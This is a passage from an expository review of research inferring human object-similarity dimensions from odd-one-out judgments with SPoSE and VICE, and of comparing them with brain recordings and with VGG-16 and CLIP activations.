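| Estimated noise ceiling | 0.673 | 0.607 | not reported |

None of the differences in accuracy is statistically significant. The two methods also estimated the probabilities of the three possible answers about equally well. VICE's advantages are that it needs fewer dimensions and reproduces a larger share of them. Both differences are significant for THINGS and food but not for adjectives.

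For THINGS, a larger share of VICE's dimensions are reproducible, but SPoSE produces more reproducible dimensions in total, about 42 (81.3% of 52) compared with about 38 (87.0% of 44) for VICE. The gap is wider for food, with about 4 from VICE and 10 from SPoSE. So VICE may be discarding some dimensions that SPoSE finds repeatedly. These extra dimensions didn't improve the predictions, so they may be finer divisions of the properties that VICE found, but some could be properties people use only occasionally.

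The methods differed much more when Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted them to small parts of the THINGS data. With 5% of the training choices, or roughly 65,000, SPoSE predicted only slightly better than guessing. With 10%, its performance depended heavily on the random start and on which choices it was fitted to. VICE was much better than guessing in both cases and varied little. The prior matters more with less data because its contribution to the loss is fixed, while the contribution of the choices grows with their number. With enough data, the two methods should therefore give nearly the same predictions. Few laboratories can collect a million judgments, so VICE's advantage on small datasets is probably the most useful result for researchers who want to run the task with their own objects.

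VICE has three settings (the widths of the spike and the slab, and the spike's share of the prior), while SPoSE has one. Accuracy is not very sensitive to them. On all three full datasets, the default values gave accuracies within 0.015 of those from the best settings.

### Picking one embedding from many runs

Even with VICE, about one dimension in eight has no close counterpart in another run on the THINGS data, so researchers have to decide which run to publish. Muttenthaler and colleagues chose the run with the median prediction error on a validation set. Hebart and colleagues ran SPoSE 72 times on the full collection and chose the most reproducible embedding, which has 66 dimensions.

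Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, fitted VICE to the same collection. They started with 150 columns, ran the program 32 times and also selected the most reproducible result, which has 68 dimensions. When one searches dozens of columns for the best match to a dimension, some correlation will be high by luck. To keep this from biasing their test of reproducibility, they used the odd-numbered objects to find each dimension's match and the even-numbered objects to measure the correlation. A match that was only lucky on the odd-numbered objects would correlate poorly on the even-numbered ones.

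Agreement between runs shows that the fitting procedure is stable. It is weaker evidence that the dimensions describe how people judge objects, because every run is fitted to the same choices and can reproduce the same chance patterns in them. Fitting the model to new choices is a better test. When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the full collection, many of the dimensions were very similar to the original 49, but this was not a fully independent replication because the full collection included the original choices.

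### How many choices are enough

Muttenthaler and colleagues also derived a bound that tells researchers how many choices to collect. It applies to both SPoSE and VICE. Suppose that every weight is rounded to one of *k* + 1 levels, and that there are *m* objects and *d* dimensions. The bound requires

*n* ≥ [*m* × *d* × log(*k* + 1) + log(1/δ)] / (2ε²)

choices. With that many, the probability is at least 1 − δ that the model's error rate on new triplets will exceed its error rate on the training triplets by less than ε.

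The proof starts with a single embedding chosen before seeing the data. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, the probability that its training error is below its true error by ε or more is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). But the fitting procedure selects an embedding because it does well on the training choices, so the guarantee has to cover every embedding it could have selected. There are (*k* + 1) to the power *m* × *d* of these. Multiplying the probability for one embedding by this number gives an upper limit on the chance that any of them has a gap this large, and setting the limit equal to δ gives the formula. The printed proposition subtracts the true error from the training error, which is the wrong order for this purpose, but the same proof works for the correct order because Hoeffding's inequality holds in both directions.

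In the paper's coarse example, there are five levels, from "zero" to "high", and δ is 0.001. For 1,854 objects and 68 dimensions, *m* × *d* is 126,072. Multiplying by log 5, which is 1.609, and adding log 1,000 gives about 202,912. With 4.7 million choices,

ε = √(202,912 / 9,400,000) ≈ 0.147

If such an embedding predicted 64% of the training choices, the bound would guarantee an accuracy of just over 49% on new ones. That is well above chance but far below the accuracy these models achieve in practice.

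Muttenthaler and colleagues suggest planning for an ε of 0.1, which would require 10.1 million choices for 68 dimensions. The 44 dimensions that VICE found in the first release would require 6.6 million, more than four times as many as the release contained, yet VICE came close to the noise ceiling on new triplets. The bound is so cautious because it has to hold even for the most misleading of a vast number of embeddings.

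Five levels may also be too few. The largest weights in the THINGS embeddings were about 2.6, so steps of 0.5 would need seven levels, which would raise ε to 0.16. Coarse rounding makes the predictions worse, and Muttenthaler and colleagues usually got the best overall guarantee with steps of 0.2 or less. Steps of 0.2 would raise ε to 0.19. The proof also assumes that choices are independent, but each worker in the full collection made about 380 of them on average.

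The bound applies only to the accuracy of predictions for new triplets of the same objects, judged by the same population. It does not cover new objects or show that the columns correspond to properties people use, since embeddings with quite different columns can have the same error rate. Testing a finished embedding on new data is also more informative than the bound. By the same inequality, 1,000 independent choices not used in the fitting would be enough to estimate the embedding's error rate to within about 0.06.

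The formula is more useful for planning, because it shows that the amount of data needed grows in proportion to the number of objects times the number of dimensions. Doubling the number of objects doubles the data needed, while the number of possible triplets rises about eightfold. A fraction of 1% of the triplets can therefore be enough for a large set of objects, provided the number of dimensions stays small.

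### Whether the number is a fact about the judge

The number of dimensions changes with the data and the method, so "68 dimensions" is not a fixed fact about the human mind in the way that the number of cone types is a fact about the eye. SPoSE's count rose from 49 to 66 with the full collection. VICE found fewer dimensions than SPoSE in the smaller dataset and slightly more in the larger one. The direct factorization method that Mahner and colleagues introduced in 2026 found only 35 in the same 4.7 million choices.

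Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Shared high-dimensional latent structure in the neural and mental representations of objects*, argue that mental representations have no small, fixed set of dimensions. They took the weights of 720 objects on the 66 SPoSE dimensions and applied principal component analysis, which replaces the dimensions with uncorrelated components ranked by how much the objects vary on them. The variance declined smoothly through all 66 components, following a power law, with no point at which the structure ended. If variance were inversely proportional to rank, for example, the sixtieth component would still have a sixtieth of the variance of the first. The original dimensions are correlated, but if many had been redundant, the variance would have dropped to almost nothing well before the 66th component.

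Gauthaman and Bonner expect the curve to continue well beyond 66 components once researchers drop the constraints of sparsity and non-negativity, but they have not yet shown this. Their analysis starts from SPoSE's fitted weights, which have only 66 columns and so cannot produce a 67th component. They also did not cross-validate this part of the analysis, so some of the variance in the last components could be noise from the fitting. A smooth decline would be unsurprising even if people used exactly 66 properties, as long as some mattered more than others.

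Their evidence from the brain is stronger. Three people looked at 8,640 photographs of the same 720 kinds of object while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The activity patterns they shared extended over about 1,000 dimensions, and this analysis did use cross-validation. Gauthaman and Bonner also measured how many dimensions the brain activity shared with the SPoSE embedding. The number increased from early to later visual areas, where it reached the limit of what they could detect. This suggests that SPoSE's fainter components are not all noise. It can't show that people's choices depend on more than 66 dimensions, because the embedding has only 66.

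A reliable brain pattern could still have no influence on how similar things seem. Han, Gauthaman and Bonner (2025), in *Behavioral relevance of high-dimensional neural representations*, tested for such an influence using brain recordings from one person who had viewed tens of thousands of natural scenes. They ranked the activity components by variance and selected 40 from the first 100. For each component, they showed online participants the images at one extreme and a random group of images, and asked which group's images looked more similar to one another. Participants did better than chance for 18 of the 40 components, which were spread over the whole range of ranks. One was component 90, whose images had no theme the researchers could name.

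So people can perceive similarities that would probably never receive a label in an interpretable embedding. But the participants saw groups of images selected to be extreme, which should make a faint resemblance easier to notice. In the odd-one-out task, they would see only three objects, and stronger properties would compete with the faint resemblance. The experiment also found no reliable effect for more than half of the components.

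The best reply to the high-dimensional view is that SPoSE and VICE do not recover every dimension in the mind. Zheng and colleagues write of the number of dimensions "supported by the data", which depends on how much data there is. Suppose that a faint property improves the average log-probability of a choice by 0.0001, and that the weights needed to represent it add 300 to the total penalty. With 1.45 million choices, the property improves the total log-probability by 145, which is less than the penalty, so the fitting removes it. With 4.7 million choices, the improvement is 470, and the property stays. The number of dimensions can therefore grow with the dataset even if people's minds have not changed. If the importance of properties follows a power law, a sparse model will still return a finite number of dimensions for any finite dataset.

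On this account, the number of dimensions should keep growing, if only slowly, as researchers collect more choices, but Hebart and colleagues have evidence that it levels off. Before collecting the rest of their data, they used subsets of the first release to predict that SPoSE would find about 66.5 dimensions with 4.5 to 5 million choices, and that the number would eventually level off at around 67.5. SPoSE found 66 in the full dataset. Few claims about dimensionality have passed a test like this, and the result makes it unlikely that a few million more choices of the same sort would reveal many new dimensions.

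The predicted limit still depends on that sort of choice. A property that matters only among dogs will hardly affect the fit, however many random triplets people judge. The 68 dimensions that Mahner and colleagues found with VICE in 2024 account for 91.2% of the variance in similarity that any model could explain given the noise. The remaining 8.8% could come from many weak dimensions.

The number of dimensions therefore depends on the judges, objects, data and method, and is meaningful mainly when these are held constant. The similarities an embedding predicts may be less sensitive to such choices. *Perceptual dimensions of wood materials* reports a VICE analysis of judgments about wood in which the five best models had five to nine dimensions. The best model's similarity matrix still correlated with those of the other four at 0.922 on average, and the dimensions kept much the same meaning.

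## What the human dimensions are and what they predict

The first SPoSE embedding has 49 dimensions, and the one fitted to the full collection of 4.7 million choices has 66. In both, some dimensions reflect what kind of thing an object is, while others reflect its use, its material or its appearance in the photograph.

| Kind of property | Examples from the two embeddings |
|---|---|
| Category | animal-related, food-related, plant-related, body-part-related |
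| Use or setting | transportation-related, bathroom-related, farm-related, childhood-related |
| Material | metal, wood |
| Colour and finish | red, white, sand-colored, colorful/playful, transparent/shiny |
| Shape and pattern | round, thin/flat, cylindrical/conical, repetitive/spiky |
| Social association | feminine (stereotypical), masculine (stereotypical) |

These groups overlap. Zheng and colleagues point out that a dimension for metal or wood can also reflect category membership, if most members of the category are made of that material. Even the category dimensions are graded, so one object can be more animal-related than another. *Dynamic representation of multidimensional object properties in the human brain* (Teichmann, Hebart and Baker, 2025) gives the example of "colorful", on which jellybeans have a higher weight than sunflowers, and sunflowers a higher weight than sugar.

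The larger dataset also produced some narrower dimensions. For example, Hebart and colleagues found a dimension for desserts where the smaller dataset had supported only one for food.

### How people name the dimensions

Riesenhuber's commentary, *How the mind sees the world*, describes most of the 49 dimensions as easy to label, with highly consistent labels across participants.

*Core dimensions of human material perception* reports a similar naming exercise. The researchers had used SPoSE to find 36 dimensions in judgments about photographs of materials, such as wool, granite and jelly. They then showed 20 people images ranging from high to low weights on each dimension and asked them to type in labels. People gave about two labels each, and the three most frequent labels for a dimension made up 81% of the answers on average. The paper also gives a range of 15% to 85% across dimensions.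 One of these figures may be a misprint, because the average could only be 81% if nearly every dimension was close to the maximum.

Even when people largely agree on a name for a dimension, some doubt remains about what it represents. One of the 66 dimensions is named "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting". All three descriptions may fit the objects with the highest weights, and the judges' choices may not show which of them mattered. SPoSE tends to merge properties that nearly always occur together, so some dimensions probably combine several properties. The materials paper also warns against treating the most frequent label as a perfect summary of a dimension.

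In 2020, Hebart and colleagues ran a test that did not depend on the dimensions' names. As Riesenhuber describes it, they showed people example images from the high and low ends of a dimension and asked them to rate other objects on the same scale. These ratings predicted how similar people would find pairs of objects. People can therefore tell what a dimension measures from examples alone and place new objects on it, but they may not think of the property unprompted when they choose an odd one out.

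Zheng and colleagues also compared the dimensions with the properties people list when asked to describe things. They predicted each of the 49 dimensions from the 5,929 properties in Devereux's collection, using the 496 objects that the two datasets share. The most influential properties usually made sense, such as "made of metal" for one dimension and "is red" for another. The median correlation between a dimension and its prediction was 0.58, so the properties accounted for only about a third of the variance in a typical dimension. Part of the gap is probably because the lists don't record how strongly a property applies.

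### How few dimensions each object needs

According to Riesenhuber's summary, the 6 to 11 dominant dimensions of each object are enough to retain 95% to 99% of the model's performance on the odd-one-out task.

In the materials study, the researchers did the same kind of analysis by setting each image's smallest weight to zero, predicting the choices again, and repeating this until each image had only one weight left. They needed 5 to 9 dimensions per image to retain 95% to 99% of the predictive performance.

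These dimensions differ between objects, so a model with only 11 columns would do much worse. For example, an image of smoke depends mainly on "cloudy", "bulbous", "white" and "grainy", and one of jade on "mineral", "green" and "gemstone". The materials paper discusses how people find the decisive properties so quickly among so many. One possibility is that the decisive properties may be those that two of the three images have to a noticeable degree, which is how SPoSE's dot product works.

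### Predictions outside the odd-one-out task

If the dimensions describe how people think about objects in general, they should also predict behaviour in other tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested three such predictions with the 49-dimensional embedding and compared its results with those from the text-derived vectors they had used before.

The first was typicality, or how good an example of its category an object is. For example, a robin is a more typical bird than a chicken. They combined several published sets of typicality norms and used the nine categories with at least 25 objects. For each category, they averaged the weights of all its members, then predicted each object's typicality by taking the dot product of its weights with this average.

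For the second test, Zheng and colleagues took 318 objects from 23 categories and predicted each object's category to be that of its nearest neighbour in the embedding. The third test used 413 objects and the 100 most widely shared of the listed properties. They trained a separate classifier to predict each property from an object's weights, tested it on objects not used to train it, and scored it by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random object with the property above a random object without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

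| | Typicality (median correlation) | Category (accuracy) | Listed properties (median AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, 49 dimensions | 0.545 | 84.6% | 0.897 |
| Word senses, 300 dimensions | 0.520 | 84.6% | 0.897 |
| Word senses, 50 dimensions | 0.418 | 71.3% | 0.873 |
| NNSE, 2,500 dimensions | 0.555 | 78.6% | 0.569 |
| NNSE, 50 dimensions | −0.254 | 33.6% | 0.718 |

The correlation for typicality varied widely between categories. It was 0.69 for weapons, 0.67 for vehicles, 0.66 for clothing, 0.62 for vegetables and 0.55 for fruit. It was lower and not statistically significant for furniture (0.43), body parts (0.42) and tools (0.34), and for animals it was −0.14. The result for animals is surprising because "animal-related" is one of the clearest dimensions. One possible reason is that the dot product favours objects with large weights, whereas people may consider an animal typical because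 it is familiar.

The 300-dimensional word-sense vectors match SPoSE exactly on categories and listed properties. They come close on typicality, where the largest NNSE vectors do slightly better than SPoSE. So these tests do not show that millions of human judgments contain information about objects that is unavailable elsewhere. The word-sense vectors combine word vectors learned from text with WordNet, a hand-built dictionary that organises word senses by their relations to one another. WordNet may have been especially useful for predicting categories.

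SPoSE needs far fewer dimensions than the word-sense vectors to reach the same scores. With 50 dimensions, the word-sense vectors fall to 71.3% on categories. SPoSE also does significantly better on a few of the listed properties, including "is pink", "is small", "is flat" and "is white". Zheng and colleagues suggest that such properties strongly affect how people compare pictures but are less prominent in written text. SPoSE is also much better at predicting the odd-one-out choices.

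SPoSE also differs from the dense word-sense vectors in having sparse, non-negative weights, which make its columns easier to interpret. NNSE applies similar constraints to text, so this advantage is not unique to SPoSE. None of the three tests depends on the columns. Rotating the whole embedding would not change the dot products or the nearest neighbours. It would not change the classifiers' predictions either, because Zheng and colleagues penalised squared coefficients. A rotated SPoSE embedding would therefore score the same even if none of its dimensions were interpretable. The tests show that the embedding as a whole contains information relevant to other behaviour, but evidence that "animal-related" or "red" is a meaningful unit has to come from other work, such as the naming and rating studies and some of the analyses of brain activity.

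### Where the dimensions appear in the brain

In *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024) looked for the 66 dimensions in functional MRI (fMRI) recordings, which measure changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Three people each saw 8,740 photographs of 720 kinds of object over 12 sessions. Each photograph appeared for half a second. The participants only had to watch for occasional artificial images, which did not require comparing objects.

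The odd-one-out judges had seen only one photograph of each object, so the embedding's weights could be wrong for other photographs of it. If the judges saw a red apple, for example, the weight on "red" would be wrong for a picture of a green apple. Contier and colleagues estimated separate weights for every photograph with CLIP, a neural network trained on images and their captions. They fitted a formula to predict the 66 weights from CLIP's activations for the 1,854 original photographs, then applied it to the rest. The new weights predicted brain activity better than the original ones for all 66 dimensions.

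Contier and colleagues then modelled the response of each voxel (a cube of brain tissue two millimetres across) as a weighted sum of a photograph's 66 values, and tested the model on sessions they had not used to fit it. The model predicted activity across much of the visual system. Its predictions were best in areas towards the back and underside of the brain that respond to objects, but were also better than chance in the earliest visual areas. Hebart and colleagues had earlier compared the same judgments with the same recordings using RSA, and found a match mostly in the higher areas. The results may differ because RSA in its usual form gives every voxel equal weight, whereas Contier and colleagues' model could find which dimensions matter for each voxel.

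Many of the dimensions matched what neuroscientists already knew about these areas. "Head-related" and "body-part-related" were associated with areas that respond to faces and bodies, and dimensions such as "outdoors" with areas that respond to scenes. "Grid/grating-related" had its largest effects in early visual cortex. Areas that specialise in faces and bodies depended on few dimensions, while early visual areas depended on many. Riesenhuber suggested in 2020 that the brain might have small local hubs, each encoding a particular combination of dimensions such as "artificial", "transportation" and "technology". The finding that face and body areas depend on few dimensions fits this idea but does not test it directly.

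This sparseness is also some evidence for this particular set of dimensions. Rotating them would not change how well the whole model predicts a voxel's response, but it would generally spread a response to "head-related" across several dimensions.

Contier and colleagues also compared the dimensions with a simpler account in which visual areas respond to categories. They used 50 categories, such as birds, clothing and vehicles, and added labels for images that contained faces or body parts. They compared these 52 categories with the 30 dimensions that best indicated them. In higher visual areas, the two models shared a median of 19% of the variance that any model could explain. The dimensions alone explained another 10%, and the categories alone another 2%. In early visual areas, the dimensions alone explained a median of 8%, twice as much as the two models shared.

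The comparison does not show how much of this advantage comes from human judgments. Apart from the labels for faces and body parts, the category model gave every photograph of the same object the same values. The dimensions had graded values that CLIP adjusted to each photograph, so they could reflect that one dog was white and another was standing on grass. A category model with graded, photograph-specific values might have done better, especially in early visual areas. But Contier and colleagues also mention that CLIP's imperfect estimates may have made the dimensions look less predictive than they are.

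Most of the dimensions produced similar maps in all three participants, and the results were also similar in a separate fMRI dataset. A few did not replicate well, including "feminine (stereotypical)", "hobby-related" and "foot/walking-related". Contier and colleagues take these exceptions as a sign that their method does not produce a consistent map for every set of values it is given.

### When the dimensions appear

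fMRI is too slow to show the order in which the brain processes different properties. Magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by neural activity, can distinguish events a few milliseconds apart. Teichmann and colleagues used MEG recordings from four people, none of whom had taken part in the fMRI study. Each person saw 22,248 photographs (12 for each of the 1,854 objects) for half a second apiece.

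For each moment after a photograph appeared, the researchers trained a model to predict the photograph's weight on each dimension from the pattern across the MEG sensors. They trained on 11 of the 12 sessions, tested on the remaining one and repeated this until every session had been the test set. Predictions were better than chance from about 80 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. By 150 milliseconds, 65 of the 66 dimensions were detectable in at least three of the four people.

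The dimensions followed two broad patterns over time. Some, including "white", "colorful/playful" and "thin/flat", peaked sharply at about 125 milliseconds, often with another response after the photograph disappeared. Others, such as "food-related", "transportation-related" and "body-/people-related", rose slowly to a peak at around 300 milliseconds. Most of the 66 dimensions belonged to the slower group.

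This supports the distinction between dimensions of appearance and dimensions of meaning, which until then had depended on how people labelled the columns. But the early group also included "plant-related". Plants have very consistent colours, so the early signal may come from their greenness rather than from the brain recognising a plant after an eighth of a second. Neither the labels nor a model that only predicts the weights can distinguish these possibilities.

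Teichmann and colleagues then trained the model on one person's data and tested it on another's. The early signals transferred well. From about 200 milliseconds, performance was worse across people than within them, except for visually uniform dimensions such as "white", which transferred well throughout. The researchers suggest that conceptual properties vary more from person to person. A weaker signal probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because performance across people dropped at around 200 milliseconds and then partly recovered. But even if people understood the objects in the same way, differences in where the later activity arises in their brains could also reduce performance across people.

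The participants in both brain studies had not taken part in the original odd-one-out experiment, and most of the photographs they saw were new, so the dimensions are unlikely to be artefacts of the fitting procedure. The brain studies are weaker evidence about what people use when they judge similarity, because redness, for example, changes activity in the visual system whether or not people consider it in their judgments.

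### What changes with the objects

The materials study shows how much the dimensions depend on what people are asked to compare. The researchers started with 8,671 concrete English nouns, narrowed them to 200 materials and found three photographs of each. They collected 1.87 million judgments from 5,038 Mechanical Turk workers. In a slight variation on the odd-one-out task, people saw a reference image above two others and chose which of the two was more like it, so guessing would be right half the time. SPoSE, adapted to two options, predicted 71.9% of the choices, against a noise ceiling of 73.8%.

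Some of the 36 dimensions, such as "metallic", "wood", "red" and "round", have counterparts among those for objects. Others, like "viscous", "grainy" and "spongy", describe the texture or physical behaviour of a substance. People presumably knew that honey is viscous before seeing these photographs, but few of the THINGS triplets would reveal it, because viscosity matters much less for telling a dog from a hammer than for telling honey from sand.

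The dimensions also depend on the proportions of different kinds of objects in the set. "Mineral" was the least sparse of the 36 dimensions, with a non-zero weight for almost every image. The researchers attribute this to the large number of minerals with their own English names. If the set contained fewer minerals, the dimension would be less prominent.

The researchers partly addressed the worry that the dimensions merely reflect the selection of materials. They removed 36 of the 56 metals and stones from the set of 200 and refitted the model 50 times, then did the same after removing 36 materials at random. Removing 18% of the materials removes about 45% of the triplets, because a triplet can be used only if all three of its materials remain. But with random removal, the correlation between the original and refitted dimensions fell by only 0.07 on average. Removing metals and stones had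 a similar effect, with slightly larger changes for dimensions such as "metallic" and "golden, shiny".

So the dimensions do not depend on the exact number of minerals. But the reduced set still had 20 metals and stones, enough to support a dimension for them, so the test cannot show what would happen if a whole category were missing. The researchers excluded food because it was too varied and hard to define as a material, and they expect that including it would have added new dimensions.

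People's choices can depend on the particular photograph as well as the object in it. In the materials study, two pictures of the same material had an average similarity of 0.84, compared with 0.5 for all pairs. The figure was 0.97 for brick but only 0.60 for onyx and 0.61 for feathers, so a different photograph of onyx could easily lead to different choices. Appearance may matter more for materials than for everyday objects, but the THINGS embeddings also represent each object with a single photograph. Contier and colleagues improved on this by using photograph-specific weights, which suggests that a single photograph loses some information for objects too.

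### What changes with the question

People in the original experiment received no rule for choosing the odd one out. Each had to decide how much to weigh appearance against meaning, and the dimensions mix the two. *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes* (Kim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the instructions specify a rule. The participants were 695 students at the University of Sydney, who saw triplets drawn from 190 THINGS objects.

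One group chose the two objects most similar in appearance, and the instructions suggested thinking about size, colour and shape. Another chose the two most similar conceptually, considering what they are used for and how one would interact with them. A third chose the two they would be most likely to find together in the real world. Three further groups did the same tasks with words instead of pictures. One training example used a parrot, a chick and a tractor. The chick and the parrot are both birds, but the chick and the tractor are both found on farms, so the correct pair depended on the instructions.

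Kim and colleagues calculated how often people grouped each pair of objects and compared the resulting similarity matrices, but did not extract dimensions from these choices. The matrices were more alike between groups that shared an instruction than between groups that shared only a format. So the question people answer can affect their judgments more than whether they see a picture or a word. The estimates for single pairs are rough because each pair appeared in only about three to five trials per group.

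The result means that no set of dimensions can be called *the* dimensions of human similarity unless the task is specified. The original experiment's open criterion could reasonably be defended as a way to learn what people consider important when nobody tells them, but the use of photographs as stimuli and the instruction to focus on the objects in them also influence what seems important. Kim and colleagues had no group without a criterion, so their data cannot show how close the usual task comes to any of the three.

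They also compared the matrices with electrical brain activity recorded while other people viewed the same objects. For each matrix, they measured the part of the relationship that the other two could not explain. Similarity in appearance had a separate effect starting at about 108 milliseconds when the judgments came from pictures. The separate effect of conceptual similarity started at 160 to 184 milliseconds, depending on the experiment. This order agrees with the MEG results. Similarity in context had a separate effect in only one of four analyses, and that effect was weak and started at 384 milliseconds. The contextual judgments overlapped heavily with the conceptual ones, so it is uncertain whether a dimension such as "bathroom-related" reflects where objects are found or what they are for.

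Other evidence suggests that pictures and language lead to similar judgments. Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, had 63 people judge the similarity of 100 photographs of scenes and, separately, of 100 sentences describing them. They concluded that the two sets of judgments share a common structure. But people who write captions choose which parts of a scene to mention, so some of the agreement could come from how the captions were written.

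### What changes with the judges

The 66 dimensions were inferred from odd-one-out judgments by 12,340 Mechanical Turk workers. Of these, 6,619 described themselves as female and 4,400 as male. The average age among those who reported it was about 37.

Some dimensions, such as colour and whether something is an animal, would probably appear in any population of sighted people. Others seem more specific to a population. Which objects look "feminine (stereotypical)" depends on a society's stereotypes, and this was one of the dimensions with inconsistent brain maps. Its masculine counterpart had one of the weakest MEG signals. However, the brain maps come from only three people and the MEG signals from four, and a property can affect choices without producing a strong response in the visual system.

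Riesenhuber's commentary begins by claiming that Hebart and colleagues had shown that people share a mental representation of objects. The embedding alone cannot establish this, because SPoSE gives all judges the same weights by assumption. The better evidence is that the dimensions also predict brain activity in people who were not among the judges. But those people were few, and the later MEG signals differed between them. Teichmann and colleagues add that dimensions derived from a crowd may favour properties most people have in common, so an unusual way of seeing objects would disappear in the average.

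In his commentary, Riesenhuber asks whether children start with a few dimensions and add more through experience, or whether the dimensions themselves change as children grow up. He notes that the odd-one-out task is simple and needs no language, which should make it suitable for groups who may represent objects differently. He also suggests extending it to sounds and abstract concepts. Hebart and colleagues recorded participants' ages partly so that researchers could study how the dimensions change over a lifetime, but 5,170 of the 12,340 participants did not give an age.

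## How a network's activations are made to judge

An image classifier cannot do the odd-one-out task because it processes one photograph at a time and outputs a score for each category it has learned. Researchers instead record its activations for three photographs, calculate how similar each pair of activations is, and count the photograph outside the most similar pair as the odd one out. This is a *simulated choice*, since the experimenter makes the comparison using the network's activations.

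In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, the study that found 68 human dimensions, Mahner and colleagues simulated a network's choices so that they could treat it like another participant in the experiment. The network was VGG-16, a 2014 classifier trained on 1,000 ImageNet categories. Neuroscientists often use it as a model of vision, and it predicts human similarity judgments fairly well.

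### The procedure

1. Pass 24,102 THINGS photographs, 13 for each of the 1,854 objects, through VGG-16.
2. For each photograph, record the activations of the 4,096 units in the penultimate layer, after the ReLU has set negative values to zero.
3. Draw three photographs at random and compute the dot product of the activations for each of the three pairs.
4. Record the pair with the largest dot product as the pair that belongs together.
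5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 20 million choices.
6. Fit VICE to the choices, starting with 150 columns and stopping after 1,000 epochs at most.
7. Do this from 32 random starting points and keep the run whose dimensions reappear most reliably in the others.

Suppose the layer had only four units, and the three photographs showed an abacus, a beetle and a bison, with these invented activations:

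| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Abacus | −1, 2, 3, 0 | 0, 2, 3, 0 |
| Beetle | 2, 1, −1, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 1 |
| Bison | 3, −2, −1, 1 | 3, 0, 0, 1 |

The beetle and the bison have a dot product of 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. The abacus and the beetle share only the second unit, which gives 2 × 1 = 2, and the abacus and the bison have a dot product of 0. The beetle and the bison have the largest dot product, so the abacus is the odd one out. VICE receives only the identities of the three photographs and the winning pair. It then adjusts its weights to make the beetle and the bison a more probable pair, as it would if a person had clicked on the abacus.

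The activations in the right-hand column already have the form of a VICE embedding. They are non-negative, each photograph has one row, and the pair with the largest dot product is chosen as the most similar. The full table of activations has 4,096 columns and reproduces every simulated choice, so fitting VICE to VGG-16 compresses a known table into a much narrower one. Nobody knows whether such a table exists for people.

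There are about 2.3 trillion possible triplets of 24,102 photographs, so the 20 million used are about one in 117,000. Each photograph appears in roughly 2,500 of the 20 million, close to the number for each object in the first human dataset. But a given pair of photographs appears together only 0.2 times on average, so most pairs never appear together. In the full human collection, each pair of objects appeared together about eight times. The method can work with so few comparisons only if the photographs differ in a limited number of ways.

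The embedding that Mahner and colleagues kept has 70 dimensions, which capture 84.03% of the variance in the similarities between images. They calculated this figure by comparing a similarity matrix based on the embedding's predicted choice probabilities with one based on the original activations. The human embedding captured 82.85% of the total variance in a test on 48 objects. Some of the remainder in the human data is noise, but noise cannot explain the network's remaining 16%, because its activations for a photograph are the same every time. Part of that 16% must be structure that 70 dimensions cannot capture. Another part may come from comparing probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, with dot products, which have no upper limit.

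### The choice of layer

Mahner and colleagues used the penultimate layer because it is close to the network's output. It also matched human judgments best among the four layers they tested. The other three were an early, a middle and a late convolutional layer, each of which computes the same features at many positions in the image. The researchers averaged each feature over all positions before computing similarities, so the odd-one-out choices from these layers ignore where in the image a feature appears.

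This comparison did not include the output scores. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, compared simulated choices from dozens of networks with people's answers. For classifiers trained with the usual objective, such as VGG-16, choices based on the output scores consistently matched people's answers better than choices based on the penultimate layer. For networks with other training objectives, the penultimate layer was often better. So no single layer is best for all networks, and comparing several networks at the same layer may favour some of them.

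Choosing the layer that agrees best with people also makes the network look as human-like as possible. This is a reasonable precaution in a study that reports differences from people, because a layer that agreed less would probably have made those differences larger.

Even with the best layer, a dot product counts all 4,096 units equally, whereas VGG-16's final layer multiplies each unit's activation by a different weight for each of the 1,000 categories. A unit that hardly affects the classification can therefore still decide a simulated choice. The choices reflect how the photographs are arranged in the layer, including aspects of that arrangement that the classifier may barely use.

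### Dot products, cosines and distances

The dot product of two sets of activations depends on the angle between them and on each set's *length* (the square root of the sum of its squared activations). Dividing the dot product by both lengths gives the *cosine*, which depends only on the angle. A third measure is the straight-line distance between the two sets, treated as points. Each measure can give a different odd one out for the same triplet.

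In a layer with two units, a photograph of a cheetah might produce activations of 8 and 2, one of a kitten 2 and 1, and one of a sofa 3 and 4.

| Pair | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, kitten | 18 | 0.98 | 6.1 |
| Cheetah, sofa | 32 | 0.78 | 5.4 |
| Kitten, sofa | 10 | 0.89 | 3.2 |
| Odd one out | Kitten | Sofa | Cheetah |

The cheetah photograph has large activations, which raise its dot products with the other two photographs but don't change the dot product between those two. Judging by dot product therefore makes the cheetah unlikely to be the odd one out in any triplet. Cosine similarity ignores the size of the activations and groups the two photographs whose activations have the most similar proportions. Distance groups the two photographs with small activations, because the cheetah is far from both.

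Muttenthaler and colleagues chose cosine similarity over the dot product because it nearly always matched people's choices at least as well. With cosine similarity and the better of its last two layers, VGG-16 matched 52.09% of people's choices, well below the noise ceiling of about 67%.

Mahner and colleagues could have used the cosine with VICE. Dividing each photograph's activation vector by its length keeps the activations non-negative and makes the dot product equal the cosine, so the rest of the procedure can stay the same. With plain dot products, a photograph that activates the layer strongly tends to be similar to everything, and some of the 70 dimensions could partly reflect this. In later work from the same group, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) convert distances into similarities between 0 and 1 with a *radial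 basis function*, which falls smoothly as the distance grows. They wanted similarities that their method could factorize directly, without simulating any choices.

A different similarity function can also change which network looks more human-like. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's choices to learn a linear transformation of each network's activations, so that some directions count more than others. On triplets of objects not used to learn the transformation, agreement with people's choices rose from 52.09% to 55.86% for VGG-16 and from 46.71% to 60.64% for a large version of CLIP, which moved CLIP from below VGG-16 to above it.

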